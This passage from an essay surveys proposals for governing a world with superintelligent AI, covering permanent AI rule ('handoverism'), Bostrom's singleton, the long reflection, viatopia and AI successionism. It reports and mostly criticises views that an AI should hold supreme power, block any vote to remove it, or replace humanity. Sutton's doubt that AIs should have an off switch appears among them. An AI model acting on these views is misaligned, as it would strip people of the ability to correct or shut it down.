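Somebody must also choose the procedure, including whether to count children, people with severe dementia or animals, how much extra knowledge to imagine people having, and how much agreement to require. A machine that acts on whatever 60 per cent of people would want will do many things that a machine with a threshold of 95 per cent will not. Yudkowsky replied that the extrapolated wishes could revise the procedure. The revision would still begin from the first version, though, and different first versions might never lead to the same procedure.

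Checking the result is even harder. If the machine reaches a surprising conclusion, people cannot tell whether it has understood something they have not or has made a mistake, because they do not yet know what they would want. Yudkowsky considered letting one trusted person review the predicted outcome and veto it, which might stop a horrifying result but not a subtly wrong one.

### The vulnerable world argument

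Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the clearest case for having such a powerful authority at all. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (useful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

His main example is "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb requires rare material and a large industrial effort, but nobody knew this until physicists worked it out. If anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, banning glass, metal and electricity would have been hopeless. In a population of billions, a few people would have used the method out of hatred, madness or a wish to extort.

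Bostrom hypothesised that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he called its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. He defined devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half of global output for more than a decade. He thought extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance might work as general remedies. The policing he imagined was a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. He suggested that a society might need to be able to build this quickly, and warned that it could make tyranny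 more likely.

Some arithmetic shows how small risks accumulate. Let n be the number of actors able to release a civilisation-ending technology, p the chance that any one of them does so in a year, and t the number of years. If the risks are independent and constant, the chance of survival is

S = (1 − p)^(nt).

If each of 100 actors has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a disaster in any year, the chance of getting through a century without one is S = 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, which leaves a chance of disaster of about 63 per cent. Suppose that one permanent ruler could remove this danger entirely, but that its rule had probability q of being as bad as the disaster. The ruler would be preferable only if q were below about 63 per cent.

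The high threshold that makes the argument seem easy to win depends heavily on the assumptions. The actors are probably not independent, because they copy each other, use the same equipment and react to the same crises. If all 100 always acted together, the yearly risk for the whole world would be only 0.01 per cent and the chance of surviving the century 99 per cent. Uncertainty about p also lowers the threshold. If p is equally likely to be zero or 0.02 per cent, its average is unchanged, but the chance of survival rises to (1 + 0.9998^10,000)/2, or about 57 per cent, and the threshold for q falls to 43 per cent.

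The assumption of constant risk matters even more. If the yearly risk begins at the same level but falls by 3 per cent a year as defences improve, the chance of disaster over the century is about 27 per cent. If it rises by 3 per cent a year as the technology spreads, disaster is almost certain. Historical evidence does not show which is more likely. Countries have held nuclear weapons for about 500 country-years without destroying civilisation. That record would be expected if p were zero or 0.01 per cent, and it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of occurring if p were 0.6 per cent. Nuclear weapons are also much harder to make than the technologies Bostrom had in mind.

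The third assumption, that the two losses are equal, favours the ruler. Survivors could rebuild after a disaster of the size Bostrom defined, but they could not escape a permanent tyranny, which is an example of lock-in, where one set of values or rulers becomes permanent. If a bad ruler were five times as harmful as the disaster, the threshold would fall to about 13 per cent. John Locke made this objection to Hobbes in 1689, mocking the idea that people would protect themselves from polecats and foxes by agreeing to be devoured by lions. Even good rule might be worth less than surviving in freedom. If people valued good rule at 70 per cent of surviving in freedom, and the disaster at zero, the threshold would be 47 per cent.

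The calculation also assumes that the ruler has perfect foresight and unchanging goals. A ruler that began well but had a 1 per cent chance each year of going permanently wrong would do no better over the century than the 100 actors.

The argument's most damaging omission is the middle ground between anarchy and a permanent ruler. Better laboratory security, inspections and the defensive technologies that Buterin favours could all reduce p or n. If together they cut the total risk by nine tenths, the chance of disaster would fall to about 10 per cent, and a ruler would have to be at least 90 per cent likely to be trustworthy to be the better bet. The argument for a singleton therefore depends on the existence of a technology so cheap and destructive that only a supreme authority could contain it. Bostrom did not claim to know that such a technology exists.

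### Policy criteria for superintelligence

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, try to describe good policy without first settling which ideology is right. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's existing priorities. For example, someone who now gives economic equality a weight of X might be justified in giving it a weight of f(X) in the new circumstances Y. They call the pattern of such changes a "vector field", after the mathematical term for a map with an arrow at every point. People with different ideologies start at different points, but their priorities may shift in the same direction.

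Their criteria come under four headings:

| Heading | What superintelligence would change | What policy should therefore stress |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Enormous gains become possible, but so do extinction and reckless races between developers | Safety work, global coordination, less turbulence, and benefits that arrive soon enough for people now alive |
| Allocation | Everyone bears the risk, and resources become vast | A share for everyone, respect for values that cost little to satisfy, and some continuity with today's distribution of power |
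| Population | Developers could create digital minds and copy them in huge numbers | Preventing the abuse of such minds and coordinating decisions to create more |
| Process | Events move quickly and precedents give little help | Wisdom, technical understanding, speed and readiness to change course |

The criterion about inexpensive values is the most original. If the economy grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times the size of today's economy. That could pay for a comfortable life for everybody, along with nature reserves, monasteries and many other things their supporters cannot afford now. Even a person who wants most of the resources for something else would have little reason to oppose this spending.

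The efficiency criteria can favour a single authority. If machines designed a "doomsday device" that was cheap to build, preventing its use could require extreme forms of agreement and surveillance. Bostrom and his co-authors say this could be a reason to prefer paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, which the actor could use to stabilise the world if disaster threatened. They also suggest gradually improving existing international institutions, so they do not commit themselves to a single authority. Such an authority would suit their demand for speed, but their criteria of continuity and a share for everyone are reasons to spread power out.

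The method is less neutral than it looks, because much depends on the form of f. For example, a libertarian may give worldwide surveillance zero weight. If superintelligence multiplies existing weights, that weight stays at zero. The libertarian has a reason to change position only if superintelligence adds to the weights. The vector field also gives the direction to move but not how far, so people who agree that the world needs more coordination can still disagree about whether to stop at a treaty or continue to a supreme ruler.

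### Who chooses the ruler?

Ben Goertzel, who has proposed a techno-progressive plan for public science, accuses supporters of rule by a single superintelligence of "AI vanguardism". He objects that a small group of experts would decide that the world is in danger, build the machine and choose its goals, and everyone else would have to live with the result. Bell and Taillandier found the same tendency in the transhumanist tradition as a whole.

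Yudkowsky designed his procedure partly to meet this complaint, by giving the programmers' wishes no more weight than anyone else's. This protects people from selfish programmers but gives the public no say in whether to build the machine. Supporters can also argue that a small group will develop AGI first in any case, so it had better be a careful one. That argument supports being careful, but governments could require care from developers without letting them choose the world's ruler.

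Goertzel's own alternative was surprisingly similar to what he was attacking. In 2012 he discussed building an "AI Nanny", somewhat more intelligent than humans and connected to worldwide surveillance and large numbers of robots. It would prevent dangerous technologies while people learned more about the singularity. He proposed two limits that most versions of rule by a superintelligence lack. The AI would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and it would avoid any action that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. The second limit has the same weakness as extrapolated wishes, because the machine would predict what the majority would think.

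### Accepting a kind ruler

By late 2026 the idea had a new name, "handoverism", and some people building AI had accepted it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) described a conversation with an employee of a large AI laboratory who expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He did not want this, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence existed, and he thought it much better than everyone dying. Teslo, a scientist and writer who had moved to San Francisco three weeks earlier, wrote that many people there considered such rule one of the better outcomes.

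Her evidence is anecdotal, and the employee is anonymous. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) cites her estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover, but this is an impression, not a survey result. Other reporting offers some support. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, some employees agreed that humanity would, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. A company slide from several years earlier had described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". A spokesperson responded that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has often called for human control and that the company trains its models not to undermine it.

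The blogger Scott Alexander openly defended a version of the idea. Teslo quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that its goals were good, he would tell it to "please arrange the world as you see fit". This is the most extreme of several proposals for handing power to AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five visions of handover: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state only protects people from force and fraud, so "handover" can mean anything from a machine police force to something like the ruling Minds of Banks's novels.

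Supporters of a handover have a serious argument based on competition. Dean Ball, who leads work on long-term futures at OpenAI, makes the first half of it in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his personal views. If a company's AI systems do everything better without people, human managers only slow the company down and have a strong incentive to step aside. Once managers at enough companies step aside, people lose control of the economy without anyone deciding that they should. Supporters can then argue that choosing one benevolent ruler is better than drifting under the control of many machines that nobody chose.

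Ball rejects this future. In a lecture at Harvard he said that insiders expect it because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Researchers who agree with him have struggled to offer an alternative. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses Boaz Barak's plan to keep humans in control by using trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stay ahead of them. The plan would require limiting the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that. Mowshowitz concludes that the only alternative he knows that is no worse than a handover is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, the argument for a machine ruler depends on the political forecast that nobody can stop its construction, which could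 be wrong.

Some supporters compare government with driving. Once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer, people have good reason to let them drive, and by the same reasoning it may seem irrational to keep control of anything a machine does better. But the driving statistics come from millions of journeys, everyone agrees on what a crash is, and a city can withdraw the cars. Handing over the world would happen once, with no earlier cases to judge by, and might be irreversible. People also disagree about what would count as governing well.

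The objection from consent applies even if the machine governs perfectly. Immanuel Kant called paternal government, which treats its subjects as children who cannot judge their own good, the greatest despotism imaginable. Amodei made a similar argument in reply to Mills's report, writing that defenders of autocracy have always promised better decisions and that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Williams doubts his sincerity, but the argument does not depend on it. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* uses the same principle to criticize Amodei's company, arguing that a legitimate process would begin by asking whether anyone should build such systems at all.

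Defenders of a benevolent AI ruler can reply that few people have ever meaningfully consented to their government. Most are born under one, and many live under dictators who are neither kind nor competent. An AI that ended war and disease might treat them better than any government they are likely to get. This reply is strong where the alternative is a dictatorship but weaker where it is a democracy, because citizens of a democracy can amend their constitution and dismiss their rulers, even though they did not choose the constitution.

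A worldwide vote to hand power to a superintelligence would not settle whether its rule was legitimate, because the vote would also bind people not yet born. John Stuart Mill thought that no one should be able to sell themselves into slavery, since doing so uses freedom to abolish it. A generation that voted for an irrevocable ruler would abolish its descendants' freedom as well as its own. Some philosophers therefore propose using any period of safety only for a "long reflection" before anyone makes permanent choices.

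People could reserve the right to take power back, which would meet much of the objection. But Bostrom's singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, including a vote to dismiss it. If the public could really dismiss the machine, the public would be the highest authority, and the machine, working under it, would no longer be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

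## Keeping many futures open

William MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who helped found effective altruism, thinks nobody yet knows enough to give the world a permanent ruler or a final form of society. He points out that even Aristotle defended slavery. Like Yudkowsky, he worries that superintelligent machines could preserve today's moral mistakes forever. MacAskill and others who share this view would therefore protect humanity from extinction, leave as many choices open as they can, and let wiser people decide later.

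### The long reflection

MacAskill called this plan "the long reflection" in 2018 interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction to almost zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend ten thousand years debating what is valuable, before anyone settled other stars or committed civilisation to one pattern. Humanity might last for billions of years, so MacAskill compared the delay to a few minutes' thought before choosing a career.

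Toby Ord, a philosopher and MacAskill's colleague at Oxford, made the idea the middle stage of a strategy for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020). According to *What is existential security?*, a commentary on the book, humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then undertake the Long Reflection before setting out to achieve its potential. In a passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord imagines people who are safe at last and can think about what they "truly desire".

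Keeping the risk low is a demanding condition. To have a 99 per cent chance of surviving MacAskill's ten thousand years, people would have to reduce the yearly risk of extinction to about one in a million.

MacAskill said it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. He would have AI systems supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. He hoped well-informed people with so much time would come to agree. If they did not, some parts of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary human flourishing, and others pure bliss.

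Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), objected that humanity cannot reach safety first and leave its momentous choices until after a long reflection. Ending the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single nuclear power, and creating either would itself be a momentous choice. People might also need to live longer, because otherwise 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for people they would never meet, yet whether to extend life so far is another question for the reflection. Stocker is right that nobody could reach safety without making some large choices, but some are easier to undo than others. Governments can leave a treaty on nuclear weapons, for example, but nobody can call back a self-copying spacecraft that has left for another star.

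Stocker also doubted that there was an answer to find. He followed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that good values can be incompatible. MacAskill has since moved some way towards this position. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that if there is no objective moral truth, people who start from different intuitions have no reason to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who agreed that only happiness matters might disagree about which experiences are best, and so want to fill the galaxies with different things. If deliberation cannot produce agreement, its supporters need some way for people who still disagree to share the future.

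### Viatopia

MacAskill now works at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, and his recent work assumes there will be far less time for thinking. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Moorhouse expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that AI research effort would keep growing at least 25-fold a year after it matched the human total, if present trends lasted that long.

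"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" replays the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times the speed to show how faster change would affect decisions. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the United States drops the bomb on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier than the one his brother made. Machines might speed up research while people and parliaments kept deliberating at their old pace.

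Many people who expect superintelligence think the only problem that matters beforehand is making it share human goals, because it could then solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that some problems will arrive before superintelligence can solve them. For example, a group could use less advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control a later superintelligence. Treaties also take years to negotiate, so work on them may need to start before superintelligence arrives.

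MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures* (2025) considers what should happen if humanity survives. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* repeats his comparison between improving the chance of survival and improving the quality of the future. Suppose humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilisation would achieve 10 per cent of its potential value. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, as would raising the achievement to 12.5 per cent without changing the risk. MacAskill admits that improving the distant future may be much harder than preventing a particular disaster. His proposals include preventing autocracy, slowing the intelligence explosion and writing expiry dates into major commitments.

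In January 2026 he named the goal of all this "viatopia", a state of society that is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, he compares it to high ground that lost walkers should climb when they don't know which way to go. He rejects utopianism because every generation's perfect society has looked terrible to its descendants. He also rejects "protopianism", solving the most urgent problem and then the next, because superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once and people would need a way to rank them.

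MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low risk of catastrophe, open options, and debate in which better arguments win. Few people would object to any of these, but they can conflict. Faster AI development, for example, might bring abundance sooner but also raise the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill asks whether to accelerate or slow down, but his list is not yet enough to settle the question.

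MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia requires an expected value at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) tests this definition by comparing two strategies. In one, a small group with good morals seizes power, with a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum. In the other, markets and democracy continue and are certain to produce a society worth 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it is the only strategy with any chance of producing a viatopia. MacAskill can partly answer this objection. He defines an outcome as a society's whole history, so people who think a coup spoils whatever follows need not count its results as near-best. For everyone else, the example is a good reason to treat the threshold as a description of success and to choose policies by their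 expected value.

### Paretotopia

Rivals will help keep the future open only if sharing it suits them better than trying to win it. Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that enormous growth would make sharing the better choice for them. He calls a future that almost everyone would strongly prefer to the present a "Paretotopia", after the economic term "Pareto improvement", a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off.

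Drexler's later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), uses logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of resources is worth the same. For example, one of two equal powers could either accept an equal share of all future resources or try to grab 90 per cent of them, staying at its present level if it failed. If the total grew by half, an equal share would be worth ln 1.5, or 0.41, and a successful grab ln 2.7, or 0.99, so the power should make the attempt if its chance of success is above 41 per cent. If the total grew a thousandfold, the values would be ln 1,000, or 6.9, and ln 1,800, or 7.5, and the chance would have to be above 92 per cent.

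Growth discourages the grab here because a power that failed would lose nearly everything it could have gained. If it still received a tenth of the enlarged total after failing, it should attempt the grab at any chance of success above 73 per cent, however large the growth, because only the ratios between outcomes matter on a logarithmic scale. Drexler's argument is therefore strongest where a conflict could destroy the new wealth. He also concedes that abundance would do little to satisfy people who want power over others.

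Agreement is easier when the two sides want different amounts. Suppose two equally strong groups face a contest in which the winner takes everything. One group is fully satisfied with 1 per cent of all resources, and the other wants as much as possible. Fighting gives each an even chance of everything, so each can expect 50 per cent of what it wants. Two small changes to the example remove the gain from a deal:

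| What the two groups want | What fighting gives them | What a split gives them |
|---|---|---|
| One needs only 1% and the other wants everything | 50% and 50% | 100% and 99%, if they divide resources 1 to 99 |
| Both want everything | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50%, if they divide resources equally |
| One needs only 1% but considers the future worthless if the other group lives as it wishes | 50% and 50% | 0% and 99%, if they divide resources 1 to 99 |

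In the first case, any share between 0.5 and 50 per cent for the modest group is better for both groups than fighting, so negotiators have plenty of room for error. In the second, the only gain from a deal is avoiding the damage of war. In the third, the modest group would rather fight unless the other group agreed to change how it lives.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar trade on a cosmic scale, in which people with ordinary hopes keep the Milky Way and a minority who want as much happiness as possible take all the other galaxies. They worry that unlimited wants like the minority's will become more common. Very rich people may turn to them after satisfying their modest wants, and superintelligent advice might convince more people that twice as much of a good thing is always twice as good. People with similar ideals can also be the hardest to reconcile. Two groups that both value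 worship but disagree about which god to worship have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist.

Threats could do more damage than failed deals. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover paid. The tools that would make promises reliable might also make such threats believable, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are not confident that any legal system could prevent them.

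### Agreeing before anyone has won

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to agree to share power before superintelligence arrives, because nobody can yet be sure who will control it. A country with a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent, but it would have no reason to share once it had won. Within a country, too, nearly everyone might now support rules against a takeover by a tiny group, including people who would oppose those rules if they expected to belong to that group.

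*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), another Forethought paper, models a deal between the United States and China. In its example, each country starts with 10 units of resources, and a race would leave the winner with 10,000 and the loser with 1. With even odds and logarithmic utility, the expected utility of racing is ½ ln 10,000 + ½ ln 1 = ln 100, the same as that of a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000. A country would therefore prefer the split unless it thought its chance of winning was above about 92 per cent.

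The calculation assumes that the rivals agree about the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95 per cent, each would demand at least 6,300 of the 10,000 units, and no division could satisfy both. Governments have often gone to war with similar confidence, so an honest shared estimate of who is ahead might be as useful as a clever treaty.

No court could enforce the deal, so the paper considers three substitutes. The two countries could grow in step and punish small violations, which works only if each can see what the other is doing and no single violation is decisive. Each could install AI systems that hold its own government to the terms, but the other side would have to verify that they do. Or the countries could jointly build an impartial force under AI control, though a force strong enough to defeat either of them would be close to a singleton, with similar dangers.

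An early deal also conflicts with the reason for keeping the future open, because people would make an enormous commitment before thinking it through. The paper gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs for very little, and a small group of insiders became immensely rich. The paper suggests letting people trade away perhaps no more than 10 per cent of their claim on future resources, and cancelling deals that one side plainly misunderstood. An agreement between countries could run for a fixed period, although each side might spend the final years of the agreement racing for a better position in the next negotiation.

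### Many societies side by side

People who divided the future would still have to live with their neighbours. Scott Alexander, the blogger who would let a trustworthy AI arrange the world, had earlier proposed a much less centralised system. His 2014 essay *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* imagines a world with unlimited islands, where any group can found a community with its own rules. It adds to Nozick's framework of competing utopias a central government that prevents wars, deals with harms that cross borders, such as pollution, and makes sure that children learn about other communities and can leave their own.

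Forethought lists Archipelago and Nozick's scheme as possible viatopias. Their weakness is the third case in the table. The central government has to decide what counts as harm, and a community that considers its neighbour's treatment of children or animals monstrous will ask it to intervene. MacAskill and Moorhouse share Bailey's worry that if majorities decide, they will ban what minorities value highly.

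Glen Weyl, an American economist, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, want to make it easier for people who disagree to decide together. In *Plurality* (2024), a book they wrote with many online contributors, they point out that people belong to several communities at once and so could not sort themselves into separate ones. They favour tools that find agreement across divisions, such as Polis, software that groups participants by how they vote on each other's statements and highlights those that every group supports. Taiwan used it in 2015, when Uber's arrival had divided taxi drivers and passengers, and the discussion helped to shape new rules. However, the process could not bind the government, and a dispute over taxis is easier to settle than one over how people should live.

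Weyl also developed quadratic voting, which protects minorities by letting people cast more votes on the issues they care about most. Everyone receives the same number of credits, and casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. With 100 credits, a person can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. Eleven people who care intensely could therefore cast 110 votes and defeat a hundred mildly opposed neighbours who cast one each. The system fails if people can vote under false identities, because one person using a hundred of them could cast a hundred votes with the same 100 credits that would otherwise give them ten.

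Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, relies more on bargaining. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle disputes over harms among themselves if negotiating cost nothing. In practice, a factory cannot negotiate with ten thousand residents. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) proposes that personal AI agents negotiate on people's behalf, and in 2026 he sketched a society of communities that people choose. Easier bargaining would help these communities settle many disputes without a central authority, but the results depend on who starts with which rights. For example, a factory would have to pay residents who have a right to quiet, but residents would have to pay a factory that has a right to make noise.

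Separate communities would also neglect goods that everybody values. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) gives the example of a million people who each own a galaxy and can use it for themselves or for something they all value. Suppose each person values a galaxy used for the common good a thousandth as much as one used for themselves. Nobody would give up their galaxy alone, but if all million did, each would gain a thousand times what they gave up. The paper tentatively concludes that people should spread power widely, which creates more opportunities for such deals, and improve their ability to coordinate. Dividing the world into independent communities would spread power but not improve coordination.

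### Purpose in a solved world

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) asks what people would do if all of this went well. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do nearly anything that physics allows and societies govern themselves wisely. Losing paid work would be the smaller problem, because people could turn to leisure. But technology could also remove the practical point of much leisure. Nobody would need to exercise if a drug kept them fit, or study if a device could put knowledge directly into the brain. A machine might even look after children better than their parents could. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy".

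He thinks people could still live good lives. They could feel great pleasure, have rich experiences and do things worth doing for their own sake. They could set themselves artificial goals, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some purposes would also remain because of other people. For example, a machine cannot supply a poem that a friend wants you to write yourself.

The long reflection would raise the same difficulty, since a superintelligence would presumably be better at moral philosophy than ten billion humans. People would have reason to continue reflecting only if it mattered that the conclusions were their own. MacAskill assumed this when he left the judging to people, and Bostrom's poem helps explain why the assumption might be reasonable. *Deep Utopia* largely sets politics aside, so it does not help decide who should control the machines in the meantime.

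### Who polices the wait, and who gains from it?

The economist Robin Hanson criticised the long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argues that small choices about work, family and technology add up, within a few decades, to changes that would be very hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson thinks only a world government could do it. Goldstein and Salib make the same point about economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted 200 years to prepare for growth on that scale would first have to stop ordinary growth.

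Ord wanted only the binding international rules needed to prevent one or two countries from endangering everyone. MacAskill now adds that superintelligence might make the reflection short. Goldstein and Salib reply that if a machine did the thinking in an hour and reached conclusions most people rejected, society would have to either force people to obey or let the machine argue its case like anyone else, perhaps with little effect.

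A more limited delay is easier to justify. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international agreement not to send settlers' spacecraft beyond the solar system, either for now or without wide approval. Hanson himself accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims to a continent and has lasted more than sixty years without a world government. But Antarctica's resources were expensive to reach, and other star systems may not be. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending ten billion one-kilogram probes at 99 per cent of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun gives out in a minute. They also expect settled star systems to be easy to defend. A single government or company that broke the agreement might therefore keep what it took, so inspectors would have to watch everyone able to launch.

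Waiting can also favour people who are already powerful. If a group with a tenth of the world's wealth earned 5 per cent a year while everyone else's wealth grew by 3 per cent, the group would own about 43 per cent after a century. Hanson adds that people would get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the wait required a broad consensus, a small group that benefited from waiting could prolong it forever.

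Refusing to wait has a similar bias, because whoever is ahead takes the most. Who a delay favours depends on what it stops. A general halt to growth would hurt the poor and the sick most, since they have the most to gain from new wealth and medicine. A ban on claiming other stars would hardly harm them, and would restrain only the few governments and companies able to get there.

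## Posthuman successors and digital citizens

MacAskill and Ord want people to take their time deciding the future, and they expect humans or their descendants to make the decisions. Successionists reject that assumption and think machines with better minds may rightly inherit the world, as children inherit it from their parents, even if humanity then dies out. Other writers prefer that humans and digital minds share the world as fellow citizens, although a digital citizen could copy itself enough times to outvote everyone else.

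### Moravec's heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic statement of the succession view in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that people inherit through culture as well as genes, and that culture now changes much faster but has so far needed humans to carry it. In his view, once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next, and our DNA "will find itself out of a job". The passages in *All quotes from Hans Moravec's* describe a "postbiological" world in which our artificial offspring have replaced us.

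Moravec welcomed the prospect of machine successors because he cared more about minds than bodies. He regretted that so much of what a person learns dies with them, and he imagined surgeons moving human minds into machines. In *Robot* (1999), he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2040 and surpass it by 2050. He called them "children of our minds" because he expected them to learn human skills and share human values. That expectation depended on how people would build them, and if it is wrong, the comparison with children loses much of its appeal.

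Hans Moravec expected those who stayed human to live on a pension. "I really see no alternative but retirement," he said in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*. He proposed lowering the retirement age step by step until it reached birth, and paying for this by taxing companies run by robots. The pensioners would therefore depend on being able to tax companies whose robots were much more intelligent than they were.

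### Sutton's four steps

In 2025, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, and Andrew Barto were named winners of the Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Later that year, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that no government or consensus speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, that they will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

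The first reason describes the present, so it cannot show that governments will never agree on limits. The last reason is plausible if the gap in intelligence is large enough, as it is between humans and chimpanzees, but the most intelligent people rarely hold the most power. Even if the prediction is correct, that would not show that succession is good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly.

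Sutton welcomes the succession of humans by AI partly because designers understand what they make and can improve it deliberately, whereas animals and plants reproduce without understanding how they work. He ranks this shift from reproduction to design with the formation of stars, planets and life. Today's AI systems don't fit his description of design well, because developers train them on huge amounts of data and cannot fully explain the results.

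Sutton also compares AIs to children. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, an extract from a 2025 essay, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did something wrong. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he saw nothing sacred about human DNA. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he considers it unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He therefore wants humans and AIs to cooperate without central control based on fear, according to *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk.

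Patel replied that kinship is no guarantee, since the Nazis were human too, and that parents try to give children good values before handing them any power. Sutton doubted that people could agree on universal values, but said that change should be voluntary.

The condition that succession be voluntary is more demanding than he seems to recognise. People who choose not to have children wrong nobody, so humanity could in principle end by consent. But if even a few million people wanted to continue, they would have a claim to land, food and safety, and humans and their successors would have to coexist. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton as saying that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist, but anyone who accepts that succession must be voluntary has to allow people to resist.

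### What would make a successor worthy?

Daniel Faggella, founder of the market-research firm Emerj, thinks people should focus on which successor they build. According to Sutner in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, Faggella defines a "worthy successor" as a being that surpasses all of humanity in capability, intelligence, capacity for survival "and (subsequently) moral value".

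Faggella has since stressed that the successor must be conscious, with a rich inner life, and must keep developing new powers and forms of life. He calls this second condition autopoiesis, a term from biology for self-creation. The two conditions rule out an unconscious machine that covers the galaxy in factories and a blissful machine that never changes.

Faggella's two conditions are better than the written definition, where the word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from capability. A very capable machine might feel nothing or enjoy cruelty. The second condition has a similar weakness, since a cruel civilisation could keep developing new powers. Neither condition requires a successor to be kind to the humans it replaces.

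Faggella's views have an audience in the AI industry. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). One researcher from a large AI company said he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would survive in them. Others at the symposium wanted to merge with machines. The cosmologist Martin Rees appears on Faggella's podcast, and the title of the episode (Faggella's *Martin Rees*) summarises Rees's position as stepping aside if the machines are conscious.

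The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who would let new machines replace humans from those who want humans to become posthumans, and regards both groups as enemies of humanity. Torres argues that the second group's plans would also end the species, because posthumans would have no reason to keep useless humans who consume resources. Torres overlooks how little a very rich civilisation would need to spend on them. Even so, humans would be safe only if the posthumans cared about them at least slightly, and nobody can guarantee that.

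### Mind, descent and the claims of the living

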